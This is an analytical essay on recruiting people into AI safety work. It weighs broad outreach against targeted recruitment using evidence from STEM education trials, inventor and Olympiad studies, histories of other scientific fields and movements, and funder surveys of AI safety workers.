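Surveys taken straight after an event usually measure what people intend to do. The Department for Education and Behavioural Insights Team's *Applying Behavioural Insights to increase female students’ uptake of STEM subjects* (2020) can be used to compare such intentions with later choices. It tested three classroom exercises for pupils about to choose their A-levels. The first explained that effort matters more than natural talent, the second that science and maths are useful in everyday life, and the third that these subjects can help a person do good. Pupils also wrote messages of encouragement to younger students.

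The researchers had planned a randomised trial in which some girls in each school would do the exercises and others would do unrelated ones about health. They dropped this plan a few days before the start because they didn't want to treat pupils in the same school differently, and pupils might have told each other what they had learned. By then the schools had booked the sessions and expected the materials, so none could serve as a control. The researchers instead surveyed pupils before the first exercise and after the last.

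Among 1,625 girls with good enough predicted grades, the share who intended to take at least two science or maths A-levels rose from 44% to 46%. The shares who intended to take maths, physics or computer science did not change detectably. The girls also became slightly less confident that they could succeed in maths or science. There was no control group, so nobody can say whether the exercises caused any of this. Confidence may fall every year as exams approach, and intentions might have fallen without the exercises.

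Thirty schools then supplied records of the subjects girls had formally chosen in that year group and the one before. The share choosing at least two science or maths subjects was the same in both year groups, but the standard error was two percentage points, too large to rule out a small effect. In the individual records, 73% of girls who said they would take at least one such subject did so. Girls who said they would take at least two were about 52 percentage points more likely to do so than similar girls who had not said so. Even if the new intentions were as firm as the old ones, a two-point rise in the share of girls intending to take at least two would lead to only about one more girl in every hundred doing so, which the 30-school comparison could not have detected.

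Part of the gap arose because the survey let pupils tick more subjects than they could take. Even so, a 73% follow-through rate is probably far too optimistic for adults who say after a podcast that they might work on AI safety, since doing nothing is easier for them than for pupils.

In the one part of the original design that survived, the researchers chose half of the schools at random and had them email parents a link to a website about the uses of science and maths. The share of girls intending to take at least two subjects rose by four percentage points more in these schools than in the others. Because the sample was too small to test the emails' effect and the two groups of schools already differed at the start, this result is hardly evidence that approaching people's families and colleagues works, but it is a reason to test the idea.

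### Five years of enrichment

English schools have also tried interventions much longer than three exercises, with laboratory trips, practical lessons and visits from working scientists for pupils aged 11 to 16. Banerjee (2017), in *Is informal education the answer to increasing and widening participation in STEM*, used national records to follow the pupils who started secondary school in 2007 until they finished their A-levels. She found no noticeable effect on the number who continued with science or maths, and no evidence that the schemes drew in more pupils from poorer families or from black ethnic minorities, whom they were partly meant to help.

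A companion study, *Does continued participation in STEM enrichment and enhancement activities affect school maths*, gives more detail on the method. It compared maths results at 16 in 300 schools that had taken part in such activities every year for five years, with nearly 80,000 pupils, against those in other state schools. The participating schools did no better. But the comparison group included some schools running similar activities, because the providers would not name the schools that had never signed up, and this would hide part of any effect. Schools also chose whether to take part. If keen schools signed up, the lack of a difference is more discouraging, but if struggling schools did, the schemes may have helped them catch up.

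These findings are evidence against the idea that repeated exposure changes the typical pupil, but they are much weaker evidence about rare cases. If the activities had turned one pupil in a thousand into a scientist, that would be about 80 of the 80,000, too few to notice when comparing percentages. People who make videos about AI risk are hoping for rare effects like this.

### What teenagers expect to become

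Policymakers started these schemes early because children's aspirations by age 14 are a good guide to whether they continue with science. *Planning Early for Careers in Science* (Tai, Li and colleagues, 2006) provided some of the best-known evidence for this. It used an American survey that began in 1988 and asked pupils aged about 14 what work they expected to be doing at 30. Live Science's *U.S. Leadership in Science May Depend on 8th-Graders* reports that the analysis covered 3,359 pupils who had earned a college degree by 2000. Those who had expected to work in science were twice as likely as the others to have a degree in the life sciences, and three times as likely to have one in the physical sciences or engineering.

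Expectations seemed to matter even more than marks. A pupil with average maths scores who expected a scientific career had an estimated 34% chance of earning a degree in the physical sciences or engineering, compared with 19% for a pupil with high scores and other plans. A recruiter who looked only at test results would have ranked these two in the wrong order. The ML4Good organiser similarly found that motivated people did better in the long run than top students.

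But an early interest can strongly predict a career and still be absent in most of the people who later enter it. Suppose one pupil in ten expects to be a scientist, and these pupils are three times as likely as the others to become one. They will make up only a quarter of the eventual scientists. The rest will come from the much larger group who had different plans at 14. A programme that recruited only people already interested in AI safety might similarly have a high conversion rate and overlook most of the people suited to the work.

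The expectation may not have caused the degree. A girl whose mother is a chemist may expect to become a scientist, and may become one, because of what she learns at home. Tai and colleagues allowed for test scores and family background, but a survey can't record everything that gives a child an interest in science. If expectations were the cause, schemes that encouraged children to see themselves as scientists ought to produce more scientists. Banerjee followed schemes with roughly that aim and found no sign that they did. Either the schemes failed to change what children expected, or the expectation was mostly a result of something else.

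### Children who grow up near inventors

American patent records provide better evidence that exposure matters. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors to find out where they grew up and what their parents earned. Children of the richest 1% of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Differences in ability explained only part of this. In New York City, children's maths scores at about age eight predicted who would later hold a patent, but accounted for less than a third of the gap between children from richer and poorer families.

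Bell and colleagues also found that children whose families moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, and tended to work on the same technologies as the people around them. A child who grew up among computer engineers was more likely to patent something in computing, even after moving elsewhere as an adult. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women nearby did so, but the number of male inventors made no such difference.

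This finding is harder to explain away than the survey of teenagers. Good schools or ambitious parents might make children more inventive in general, but they wouldn't normally steer them towards medical devices in one city and software in another. But families choose where to live, and a parent who moves for an engineering job brings an interest in engineering with them, so some of the effect may come from parents rather than the neighbourhood.

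These records suggest that many able people never enter a field because they never meet anyone in it, which is encouraging for supporters of broad outreach. Bell and colleagues estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the rate of white men from rich families. Few people grow up near an AI safety researcher, so there could be many who would do good work in the field if they knew about it. But the children in these records had years of contact with inventors, through neighbours, friends' parents and perhaps summer jobs, and nobody has measured how much of that contact a two-hour podcast can replace.

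### Olympiad scores and later research

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, studied ability at the other end of the scale. They followed people who had competed between 1981 and 2000 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students scored out of 42 points. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers later in life and 4.5% more citations. If that relationship holds across the range, someone who scored ten points more than a teammate would publish about 30% more papers and receive about 55% more citations. Scores still predicted output decades later, even though all the contestants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries.

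The contrast was larger for the Fields Medal, which a gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. A field that needs a few extraordinary mathematicians could therefore find many of the most likely candidates in a list of prizewinners, as supporters of targeted recruitment hope.

It is less clear whether such a list would work for AI safety. Olympiad contestants have a few hours to solve problems with known solutions, and alignment research resembles this less closely than research mathematics does. Scores may reflect coaching and encouragement as well as talent, and cumulative advantage may widen the gaps afterwards. If so, high scorers would still be likely to do well, but a recruiter would be wrong to conclude that lower scorers could not have done as well with the same support.

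Agarwal and Gaule's other main result suggests that support matters a lot. Contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. The Olympiad had identified these people as teenagers, but much of their potential contribution to mathematics was still lost. Some may have preferred medicine or business, or needed to support a family, so not all of the gap is wasted talent.

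The two sets of records are easier to reconcile than the arguments people build on them. Bell and colleagues found able children who never came into contact with invention, which is a reason to spread information widely. Agarwal and Gaule found that early performance predicts later research, so there is also a reason to select on it. Neither finding shows what effect a recruiter would have, since sending someone a link is different from moving a poor child to another neighbourhood or choosing a mathematician by score.

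A cheap test could draw on both. Around 600 teenagers compete in the Olympiad each year, and those from poorer countries have proven ability but fewer routes into research. An AI safety organisation could offer a randomly chosen half of this group a mentor and a paid place on a summer programme, then compare what the two halves had done ten years later. Even if it pooled several years' contestants, it would probably learn more about who accepts the offer than about who becomes a researcher.

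## How other research fields and movements grew

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was deciding how to build up research on the risks of advanced AI, and a staff member began reading about how other young fields had grown. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes eight of them and draws on more than fifty book-length histories that Muehlhauser read or skimmed. Its main conclusion is that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, from workshops and professorships to student clubs and popular media, and that these methods often worked.

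Muehlhauser most closely studied bioethics, which deals with moral questions in medicine. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Foundations and other early funders had spent roughly $10–20 million, much of it on institutes where theologians, philosophers and other scholars worked full time. When government commissions and courts began to ask for expert advice, these scholars, rather than doctors, had already done the work, because most doctors had regarded the subject as a distraction. One of the two leading institutes had only 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students three years after it opened. A small group was enough to found a profession, though he thinks the funders were lucky to have such a large effect.

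### Publicity before results

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people who have died, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology in which tiny machines called assemblers would build objects by bonding atoms together with great precision. Cryonics has had advocates since the 1960s and molecular nanotechnology since the 1980s, but neither has attracted many scientists or much money. Muehlhauser suggests that the advocates may have harmed their own prospects, in roughly these steps:

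1. They wrote books and gave interviews for the general public before they had done much technical work.
2. The media took a great interest. This annoyed scientists in the nearest established fields, which were chemistry and cryobiology, the study of living things at low temperatures. Those scientists saw an idea with no compelling evidence getting more attention than their own research, and some wrongly believed it was getting a lot of money too.
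3. The advocates also spoke dismissively of the established scientists.
4. The scientists responded by keeping the advocates out of their professional life.
5. The new fields thereby lost the people and research funds they could most easily have drawn on.

He offered this as a rough impression and was very uncertain whether it had made much difference. He wrote that doubts about whether anyone could revive a frozen person or build an assembler might entirely explain the slow growth.

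One of his sources for cryonics is *Cold War* (Darwin 1991), a history by a leading cryonicist who called himself one of the "generals" in the conflict. It is partisan, but it quotes letters and minutes from the other side, and it shows that the quarrel took years to develop. Robert Ettinger launched the movement in 1964 with a popular book, *The Prospect of Immortality*. Four years later Arthur Rowe, who became one of the movement's sternest critics, was still willing to give a cryonics group practical advice by telephone on how to freeze its first patient. In March 1969 five cryobiologists sat on its scientific advisory council. Within about a year, colleagues had pressed all of them to resign.

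The exclusion became formal in 1982, when members of the Society for Cryobiology voted by a large majority for bylaws that let its governors refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead "in anticipation of their reanimation". The rule lasted until 2017. In 1985 the society's board refused to publish two research summaries by cryonicists about cooling dogs, although the work did not concern freezing the dead and the society's president had defended it. Darwin also reports that a president of the society threatened to organise a boycott of the company that made storage vessels for cryonics. He heard this from a manager at the company who wanted to stay anonymous.

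The best evidence about motives is a letter that the cryobiologist Peter Mazur wrote to the society's lawyer less than a year after the 1985 meeting. He gave three reasons for wanting to keep cryonicists out: their approach had no scientific validity, the media paid attention to it, and they charged clients. He was writing to an ally, so he had little reason to invent a motive. The letter supports the idea that publicity mattered, but as one of three complaints.

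The cryonicists' own rudeness is less clearly a cause. Darwin says their criticism was mild and never personal from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s, while cryobiologists were already denouncing them. He dates their aggressive stance to the mid-1980s, after the ban. He would naturally remember his own side as polite, but if he is right, the cryonicists' hostility was more a result of being excluded than a cause of it. He recalls several cryobiologists saying they would have no quarrel with cryonicists who stopped freezing people and paid for basic research instead. In 1974 one cryobiologist proposed a study of the current freezing methods, but the cryonicists turned it down because they couldn't afford it. Early cryonicists came to believe that research money would have bought them support, or at least silence. AI safety has far more money to spend on research than cryonics ever had.

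The history of molecular nanotechnology fits the five steps less well. Eric Drexler, its founder, published a popular book in 1986 and a detailed technical one only in 1992. But chemists still had not shut him out in November 1998, when his institute held a conference that MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes as packed with prestigious scientists. A Nobel laureate in physics gave the keynote. Drexler lost influence a few years later, as the American government put large sums into nanotechnology and spent them mostly on chemistry and materials science. Competition for that money may have contributed more to his loss of influence than lingering resentment of his popular book.

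Drexler's best-known opponent, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley, argued that assemblers were physically impossible. If he was right, chemists had a good reason to keep their distance, and publicity isn't needed to explain why they did. But the physics remained in dispute. After Drexler and Smalley debated in print in 2003, The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, maintained that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. Smalley's second objection is more relevant to AI safety. He believed that speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology would reduce public support for the whole field. People who warn a mass audience about AI are likewise telling the public that other AI researchers' work is dangerous, and some of those researchers will probably resent it, however polite the warning is.

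So far, machine-learning researchers have not united against AI safety as cryobiologists did against cryonics. Leading AI conferences now accept many AI safety papers, whereas cryonicists couldn't get two summaries about dogs published. A careless campaign could still lose goodwill among people the field wants to recruit, but it would have to reverse a good deal of acceptance to provoke similar opposition.

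### Seminars for professors and judges

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, for example by comparing the cost of a precaution with the cost of the accidents it would prevent. The law professor Henry Manne promoted it from the 1970s onwards by teaching people who already had influence over the law. He ran courses of several weeks that taught economics to law professors, then a similar course for federal judges. He also set up fellowships that paid economists to take a law degree. According to Muehlhauser, citing a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, 16 of the 33 fellows found academic posts, mostly in law schools. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended the course for judges.

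Nearly half of the fellows (16 of 33) got academic jobs, while about 14% of BlueDot's students got a full-time role in AI safety. But an economist who is willing to go through law school is already unusually committed, and some of the 16 would surely have become academics without Manne. The sample was also small, and there was no comparison group.

The judges' course, described in *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024), allows a better test. Manne invited every federal judge, of whom there are now roughly 860, and admitted them in the order they applied. He covered their expenses at a beachside hotel and let them bring their families. For two weeks they attended demanding lectures by economists such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. From its second year until the late 1980s, the course had more applicants than places. In the earlier table's terms, a chosen group heard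 about the course and the organisers took nearly everyone who came.

Places on the course went to whoever applied first, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. This let Ash and colleagues compare how judges' decisions changed after the course with the decisions of judges who attended in other years. Judges who had taken it used more economic language in their opinions, and the appeal judges among them voted against labour and environmental regulators about 16 percentage points more often, a large change for two weeks of teaching. Some judges may already have been changing their minds, since their votes on regulators showed an unexplained trend in the three years before they attended. The effect on their language also faded, perhaps because other judges were picking up the same ideas elsewhere.

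The Center for AI Safety's estimates depended on a guess that a party for machine-learning researchers would slightly change what they worked on. Manne's course suggests that a short event can change how established professionals do their jobs, at least if they spend two weeks studying. But a federal judge has a job for life and can apply a new idea to the next case, while a researcher persuaded at a conference still has to find a supervisor, an employer or a grant before changing subject.

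Law and economics also had advantages that no seminar could provide, including plenty of easy discoveries. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, compared writing in the field to "knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat". He joked that he had won tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Young academics could therefore join the field while advancing their careers. In AI safety, this is easier for people who work on the well-defined problems that Wentworth complains about than for people who work on the problems he thinks matter.

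Money was the other advantage. Manne once wrote to eleven large companies asking for $10,000 each and stressing what economics could do for antitrust law. All eleven paid within weeks. Between 1985 and 1989 conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million more, mainly for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had these programmes, other schools felt they had to keep up. Muehlhauser, discussing the wider free-market movement, warns that this strategy may not work as well for ideas that don't benefit rich and powerful backers.

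The history of law and economics also weakens the argument that a young field must not insult neighbouring fields. Baird recalled that Richard Posner, a leading figure in law and economics, would study family law for six weeks and then publish articles showing that everyone in it was completely wrong. The specialists would reply that they were only 80% wrong. This did law and economics no obvious harm, probably because the articles had substance and appeared in journals where the specialists could answer them. Bioethicists irritated doctors too, but prospered because courts and government commissions listened to them anyway. Rudeness is much riskier for a field that depends on neighbouring fields for recruits and has no results to show them.

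### Movements that grew through public concern

Environmentalism grew in almost the opposite way. In 1965, 17% of Americans in a Gallup poll chose air and water pollution as a problem that deserved more government attention. By 1970, 53% did. That April, some 20 million people are supposed to have taken part in the first Earth Day, at about 12,000 local events with almost no help from large donors. Muehlhauser could not find the source of the 20 million figure, but notes that even a third of it would be enormous. The Sierra Club, one of the oldest environmental groups, grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985.

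Far fewer people worked on the problem for a living. The movement had two full-time lobbyists in Washington in 1969, and its twelve leading organisations had 40 in 1975 and 88 in 1985. Mass concern seems to have produced mostly members, small donors and voters, whose support then paid for a modest professional staff. Similar support would be useful to people campaigning for AI regulation. It is unclear from this history whether Earth Day also produced more ecologists or pollution chemists, which is the kind of result that matters for recruiting alignment researchers.

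The environmental movement grew through early funding and luck as well as public concern. Foundations gave early money to nearly every environmental organisation that began in the 1960s and early 1970s, and philanthropists helped to fund Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book about pesticides that alarmed much of the public. Some of the movement's greatest successes were accidents. One senator, Henry Jackson, was responsible for a 1969 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. Campaigners have since used it to challenge many of those projects in court, but the main environmental organisations had almost no part in creating it and did not at first see why it mattered. Still, such a bill is easier to pass when many people are worried about pollution.

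Animal advocacy is a clearer example of a movement whose leaders were drawn in by a popular work. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, published in 1975, has sold millions of copies. When Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animals, asked about 40 current leaders of the movement what had drawn them in, more than half mentioned the book. Perhaps 20 leaders out of millions of readers is a tiny fraction, but the book may still have been the movement's most effective way of recruiting leaders. Nobody knows how many of the 20 would have joined without it. They may also have overstated its influence, since they were often recalling events from decades earlier and nearly everyone around them admired the book.

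### Paying for training in an unpopular specialty

In the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation, an American charity, decided to spend almost all its money on geriatrics, the medical care of old people. It paid for research centres, fellowships, new courses and the training of teachers, and helped to get questions about old age into medical licensing exams. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the specialty would have grown much more slowly without the foundation, but he notes that some projects disappointed and that it is hard to judge how efficiently the money was spent.

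The number of certified geriatricians in the United States fell from about 10,000 in 2000 to about 7,400 in 2022. Over the same period, the population aged 65 and over grew from 35 million to about 58 million, so the number of geriatricians per older person fell by more than half. The 2000 figure was somewhat inflated because, until the mid-1990s, experienced doctors could take the certification exam without completing a fellowship, and many later let their certificates lapse.

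Low pay is a common explanation for the shortage. A geriatrician spends at least a year in extra training and often earns less than a general physician who skipped it. Appointments are also long, many patients have several incurable conditions, and other doctors don't consider the work glamorous. A fellowship makes the training year cheaper but doesn't change the pay or working conditions over the next thirty years. The grants may well have prevented a steeper fall, and a count of specialists doesn't include the nurses, social workers and ordinary doctors whom Hartford's programmes taught to care for old people. Still, the decline suggests that training money alone can't keep a field growing if the jobs that follow are unattractive.

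Many technical jobs in AI safety pay well, so the comparison applies only to parts of the field. It fits the theorists who told Wentworth that they had worked unfunded until they burned out. Several years of salary would help them more than another introductory course.

### A short book and a summer course

People who believe in the value of popular science writing often cite molecular biology. In 1943 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who already had a Nobel Prize, gave public lectures in Dublin on how physics might explain living things. They became a short book, *What Is Life?*, the next year. Schrödinger asked how a gene could be so small and yet stay the same for generations. He suggested it was a kind of irregular crystal whose structure carried a code.

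Francis Crick, Maurice Wilkins and James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1962 for their work on the structure of DNA, all later said that Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* had influenced them. Crick and Wilkins were physicists who had spent the war on weapons research, and Watson was a student who had been interested mainly in birds. Anyone could buy the book, but it appealed particularly to physicists, because one of the most eminent of them was telling them that biology contained a deep problem of the kind physicists work on. Many were also ready for a change of subject after the war.

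Readers convinced by Schrödinger's book still needed a way to start working in biology. In 1945 Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology in the 1930s, began a summer course on the viruses that infect bacteria at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York. These viruses multiply within about half an hour and need only simple equipment, so a newcomer could do real experiments within days. Seymour Benzer, a physicist at Purdue University, needed both the widely sold book and this narrowly aimed course. He read the book, took the course in 1948 and went on to map the inside of a gene in unprecedented detail.

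Schrödinger built much of the argument of his popular book about genes on a paper about mutations that Delbrück had co-written in 1935. The Rockefeller Foundation had also been using its money to encourage physicists and chemists to work on biology since the 1930s, and one of its fellowships had brought Delbrück to America. The book would probably have recruited fewer physicists if none of them could have found a laboratory to work in.

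Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* suggests that a popular account can attract good people without being accurate. The Nobel-winning molecular biologist Max Perutz concluded in the 1980s that what was true in the book wasn't original, and that most of what was original was known to be false when it appeared. This doesn't seem to have hurt Watson and Crick, perhaps because they went on to learn the subject properly. But the book's reputation rests on what a few famous scientists remembered, and physicists who enjoyed it but went back to physics had no reason to mention it in their memoirs.

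### Ten technologies compared

In a project posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Snodin and a colleague, Megan Kinniment, took a more systematic approach than relying on single stories. They examined ten academic fields that each set out to develop a technology, including AI, fusion power, quantum computing and RNA vaccines. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and expertise without depending on a particular small group of people or funders. For each year, usually from 1920 to 2020, they recorded which of 29 conditions held, such as a prototype existing or a prestigious person promoting the idea.

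Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. Genetic circuits took 5 years and meat grown from cells took 63. In the two decades before becoming self-sustaining, most of the eight gained funders who would accept failure, a network of researchers, practical designs and early prototypes. Many of the fields succeeded without much public awareness of the technology, an eminent champion or an idea that easily excites people, all of which advocates of broad outreach might value. Snodin points out that these could still have helped where they were present.

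The two fields that had not become self-sustaining were atomically precise manufacturing and a research programme that aims to repair the damage of ageing. Both had had risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more, so money wasn't enough. Unlike the other eight, they were opposed by mainstream scientists and had no early prototypes. The opposition supports the idea that antagonising neighbouring fields stunts a field's growth, but only one of the two cases is new evidence, because atomically precise manufacturing is essentially Drexler's nanotechnology, which Muehlhauser had already used as a case.

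With so many conditions and so few failures, the pattern could also be a coincidence. If each of the 29 conditions had been missing from exactly two of the ten fields, picked independently at random, there would be about a one in seven chance that two or more conditions were missing from the two fields that failed. The two conditions probably aren't independent either, because scientists are more willing to attack an idea that nobody has demonstrated. Snodin also suspects bias, because he and Kinniment knew the two unsuccessful fields through futurist circles, which may favour very ambitious ideas that mainstream science rejects.

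Publicity helped some of the successful fields. Meat grown from cells received a lot of press attention from 2005, when it was far from being a product, and this did not turn scientists against it. A televised tasting of a hamburger in 2013 made it much better known and reduced people's disgust, at about the time the researchers judged the field self-sustaining. In fusion research, a false news report of a controlled reaction in 1951 convinced several governments that they were behind in a race, and they sharply increased their spending. DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures out of DNA, grew with less publicity. The scientist Ned Seeman spent about twenty years producing results before other groups joined him.

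People who were not experts in the fields wrote these simplified summaries, usually spending 10 to 20 hours on each. The same person judged when a field had become self-sustaining and which conditions held at the time, which could make those conditions seem more closely linked to the field becoming self-sustaining than they were.

Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research and partly because good sources existed, and historians write more about movements that succeeded or failed spectacularly. It is therefore easy to overlook fields that sought attention early, upset nobody and slowly became ordinary university departments, as well as small groups that recruited selectively, avoided the press and disappeared. Without knowing how many of each there were, we can't say whether early publicity makes a field more likely to fail, even if it did harm cryonics.

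## What people working on AI safety say brought them in

Coefficient Giving has twice asked people in its own areas of work the question that Lewis Bollard asked animal advocates. It ran the surveys in 2020 and 2023, when it was called Open Philanthropy, partly to find out whether its grants were working. The first covered "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the distant future, and the second covered work on global catastrophic risks. Both surveys were broader than AI safety but included many people who worked on AI or planned to.

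Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the 2020 survey, which was open only to people the funder invited. Staff asked well-connected advisers to recommend people they had become aware of since 2017 whose careers looked especially valuable. They invited 242 people and offered each $200, and 217 completed a form that took two or three hours. Respondents listed anything that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with siblings or classmates who had a similar start in life, and then chose the four things that had mattered most. At least half of their 867 choices had no clear link to effective altruism or related communities. Some people named things recruiters can't provide, such as a supportive family or an open mind.

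In 2023 the funder asked respondents to name the four biggest influences on their current career path, again without showing them a list. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports the answers of 329 people, including staff at AI companies, research and policy organisations and field-building groups, as well as promising people early in their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% effective altruism conferences and 11% Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Only 2%, or six people, named MATS. Altogether, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

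These percentages combine how many people an influence reached with how strongly it affected them, so MATS could have strongly affected its participants despite its low figure. It had existed for only about two years and had room for few people, while Yudkowsky had been writing for a large audience since the 2000s. MATS's own records of its alumni are a better guide to its effect on the people it admits.

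### How the sorting changes the result

The published table contains 426 mentions, not counting sub-entries twice. It leaves out influences that fewer than five people named, as well as personal ones such as a partner or "inherent curiosity". The mentions can be grouped by who was able to take part:

| What people named | Mentions | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Books, blogs and online forums | 129 | Anyone |
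| University groups | 82 | Mostly students at that university |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | Anyone could read it, but fewer people got a call with an adviser |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | People who applied, usually because they were already interested |
| Camps, bootcamps and fellowships that choose their participants | 33 | Those whom the organisers picked |
| Everything else, mainly employers, funders and other groups | 78 | Hard to tell |

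These answers can support either strategy, depending on how one classifies the influences. A supporter of broad outreach could count university groups and 80,000 Hours as broad, since both welcome strangers. Broad influences would then have 277 mentions, or 65% of the total, and targeted ones would have 71. A supporter of targeted recruitment could reply that admissions offices had already selected the groups' members, and that 80,000 Hours also advises people one to one. If both count as targeted, along with the conferences, targeted influences have 219 mentions and broad ones have 129.

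In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), respondents rated how much each of 34 influences had helped or hindered them, and Rose's team converted the ratings into points. University groups received 65–75% of the points for effective altruism groups of all kinds, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40–55%. Of the respondents, 61% had studied at one of fifteen leading universities. Open meetings may therefore work well mainly at selective universities. But the four groups were also older than many others, some respondents had helped to run the groups they praised, and the funder's advisers may have known more people from those universities.

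80,000 Hours is harder to classify as broad or targeted, because people who name it may mean an article, a podcast or a conversation that changed their plans. The organisation has recently changed both its broad outreach and its targeted recruitment. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reports that it cut spending on online advertisements and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact. Over the same period, it started making its own videos and restarted a headhunting service.

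Open Philanthropy also tried to find out whether the most valuable people had come in by different routes from the rest. Its advisers guessed how much good each 2020 respondent's career would do, and staff recalculated the results with more weight on the careers the advisers rated highly. Books and other written works then did slightly worse, groups did slightly better, and the four universities' share of points rose from 44% to 53%. If the guesses were sound, this mildly supports recruiting at selective places. But the advisers may have rated people they had met more highly, and they were more likely to have met someone who had joined a well-known group than someone who had read a book alone.

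None of the 34 efforts in the survey earned more than a tenth of the total points, and the highest-scoring earned about forty times as many as the lowest-scoring. Before the survey, Rose and a colleague had thought that a few efforts might have had more than a hundred times the impact of the rest.

### A book, then an invitation

Bergal's essay also includes nine career stories. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction when he was 14 and discovered LessWrong and effective altruism through it. At 17 or 18 he went to a summer programme where he met people from that community. He then made friends in the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to work in finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague".

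In his second year Nanda had a call with 80,000 Hours. The adviser convinced him that he could try AI safety without being sure of it, and put him in touch with people who worked in it. He already knew some of them but had never thought to ask. After graduating he nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, then chose a year of AI safety internships instead. He didn't think the research from the first two internships achieved much, but he learned from them that there were real jobs he could do. Anthropic hired him afterwards.

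Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, also started with a book. When he arrived at Harvard, somebody gave him *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival. Harvard had no formal AI safety group yet, but seven to ten people met each week in a dining hall to talk about such threats, and Wu joined them. He went to a long workshop in California, then a bootcamp on interpretability, and later became director of the Harvard group. He gives much of the credit to the students who noticed him early on and "made sure to bump me to apply to things".

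Anyone could have read either book, and most of their readers never got involved in AI safety. Nanda and Wu also met people who took a personal interest in them, but those people might never have encountered either man if he hadn't already been curious. If both the book and the invitation were necessary, removing either would have prevented the career. An evaluator who credited one career to the author and another to the student group would therefore count the same career twice.

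The order varies in the other stories. Five of the nine people began with something written for a general audience. Two others, Max Nadeau and Adam Kaufman, had thought about the dangers of very capable AI before they met anyone in the field. Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but didn't know that anyone was working on making it go well. Someone like him doesn't need persuading, and he could have learned about the field from a single news report that mentioned it.

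All nine later met people through a group, a programme or an event. Bergal suspects that people who have followed the subject online in a detached way start to take a career change seriously when they meet others at a similar stage. She also thinks an event can do this without being exceptionally good, while most people who write or make videos should expect a small audience. But she picked the stories herself to illustrate effects she had seen, so they are good evidence that this sequence happens but not of how often it does.

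### How far to trust the answers

The respondents were known to the funder, its advisers or the organisations it supports. In 2023 the team found some respondents through field-building organisations, whose staff are more likely than most to value field-building. The surveys might have missed an engineer who read a newspaper article, studied alone and joined a company's safety team, so they probably overstate how many people enter through the community.

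Respondents also knew that the organisation surveying them funded many of the programmes they might name, and some may have hoped for a grant. In 2020, Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among the influences when respondents saw it on a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to think of influences themselves. Rose recommends mostly ignoring its high ranking, partly because respondents may have been crediting it for the other organisations it funded. The headline figures from 2023 come from a question without a list, which avoids the worst of this problem.

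Memory is another difficulty. In a sample of 50 forms from 2020, about one respondent in five named a group, book or organisation among their four most important influences, but later preferred a different one when choosing from the list. People who contradict themselves within one form can't be very reliable about what they would have done without a particular influence. Vivid events may also be easier to recall than gradual ones. Kaufman thinks a conversation with Buck Shlegeris in a hot tub at a retreat was probably decisive in getting his current job. He may well be right, but the influence of months of reading may be harder to remember.

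The surveys are also out of date. Bergal says the 2023 answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, and she warns against treating them as a guide to what works best now. Before 2023, many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now often encounter AI safety first. The figure for effective altruism conferences is therefore especially doubtful as a forecast.

80,000 Hours nevertheless cites the 60% figure as evidence that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without field-building. The survey shows that people value these projects, but not how many would have entered the field another way. 80,000 Hours was also the second most common answer in the survey, so it has an interest in crediting field-building with the growth.

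### Asking people who did not enter

Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey is mainly about success stories. The survey covered harm as well as help, and respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for organisations and writing associated with the rationalist community around Yudkowsky's essays. But the respondents were people who had stayed, and anyone the same essays had put off entirely would not have received the survey.

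A survey of people who heard about AI risk but did something else would supply the missing comparison. Suppose that 25% of those who entered the field had belonged to a university group, as in 2023. If only 5% of similar students who chose other careers had belonged to one (an invented figure), the odds of membership would be about six times as high among those who entered. If 20% had (also invented), the odds would be only a third higher, and the groups would look much less important. Even the larger gap wouldn't prove that the groups changed students' plans, because students who join are often interested already.

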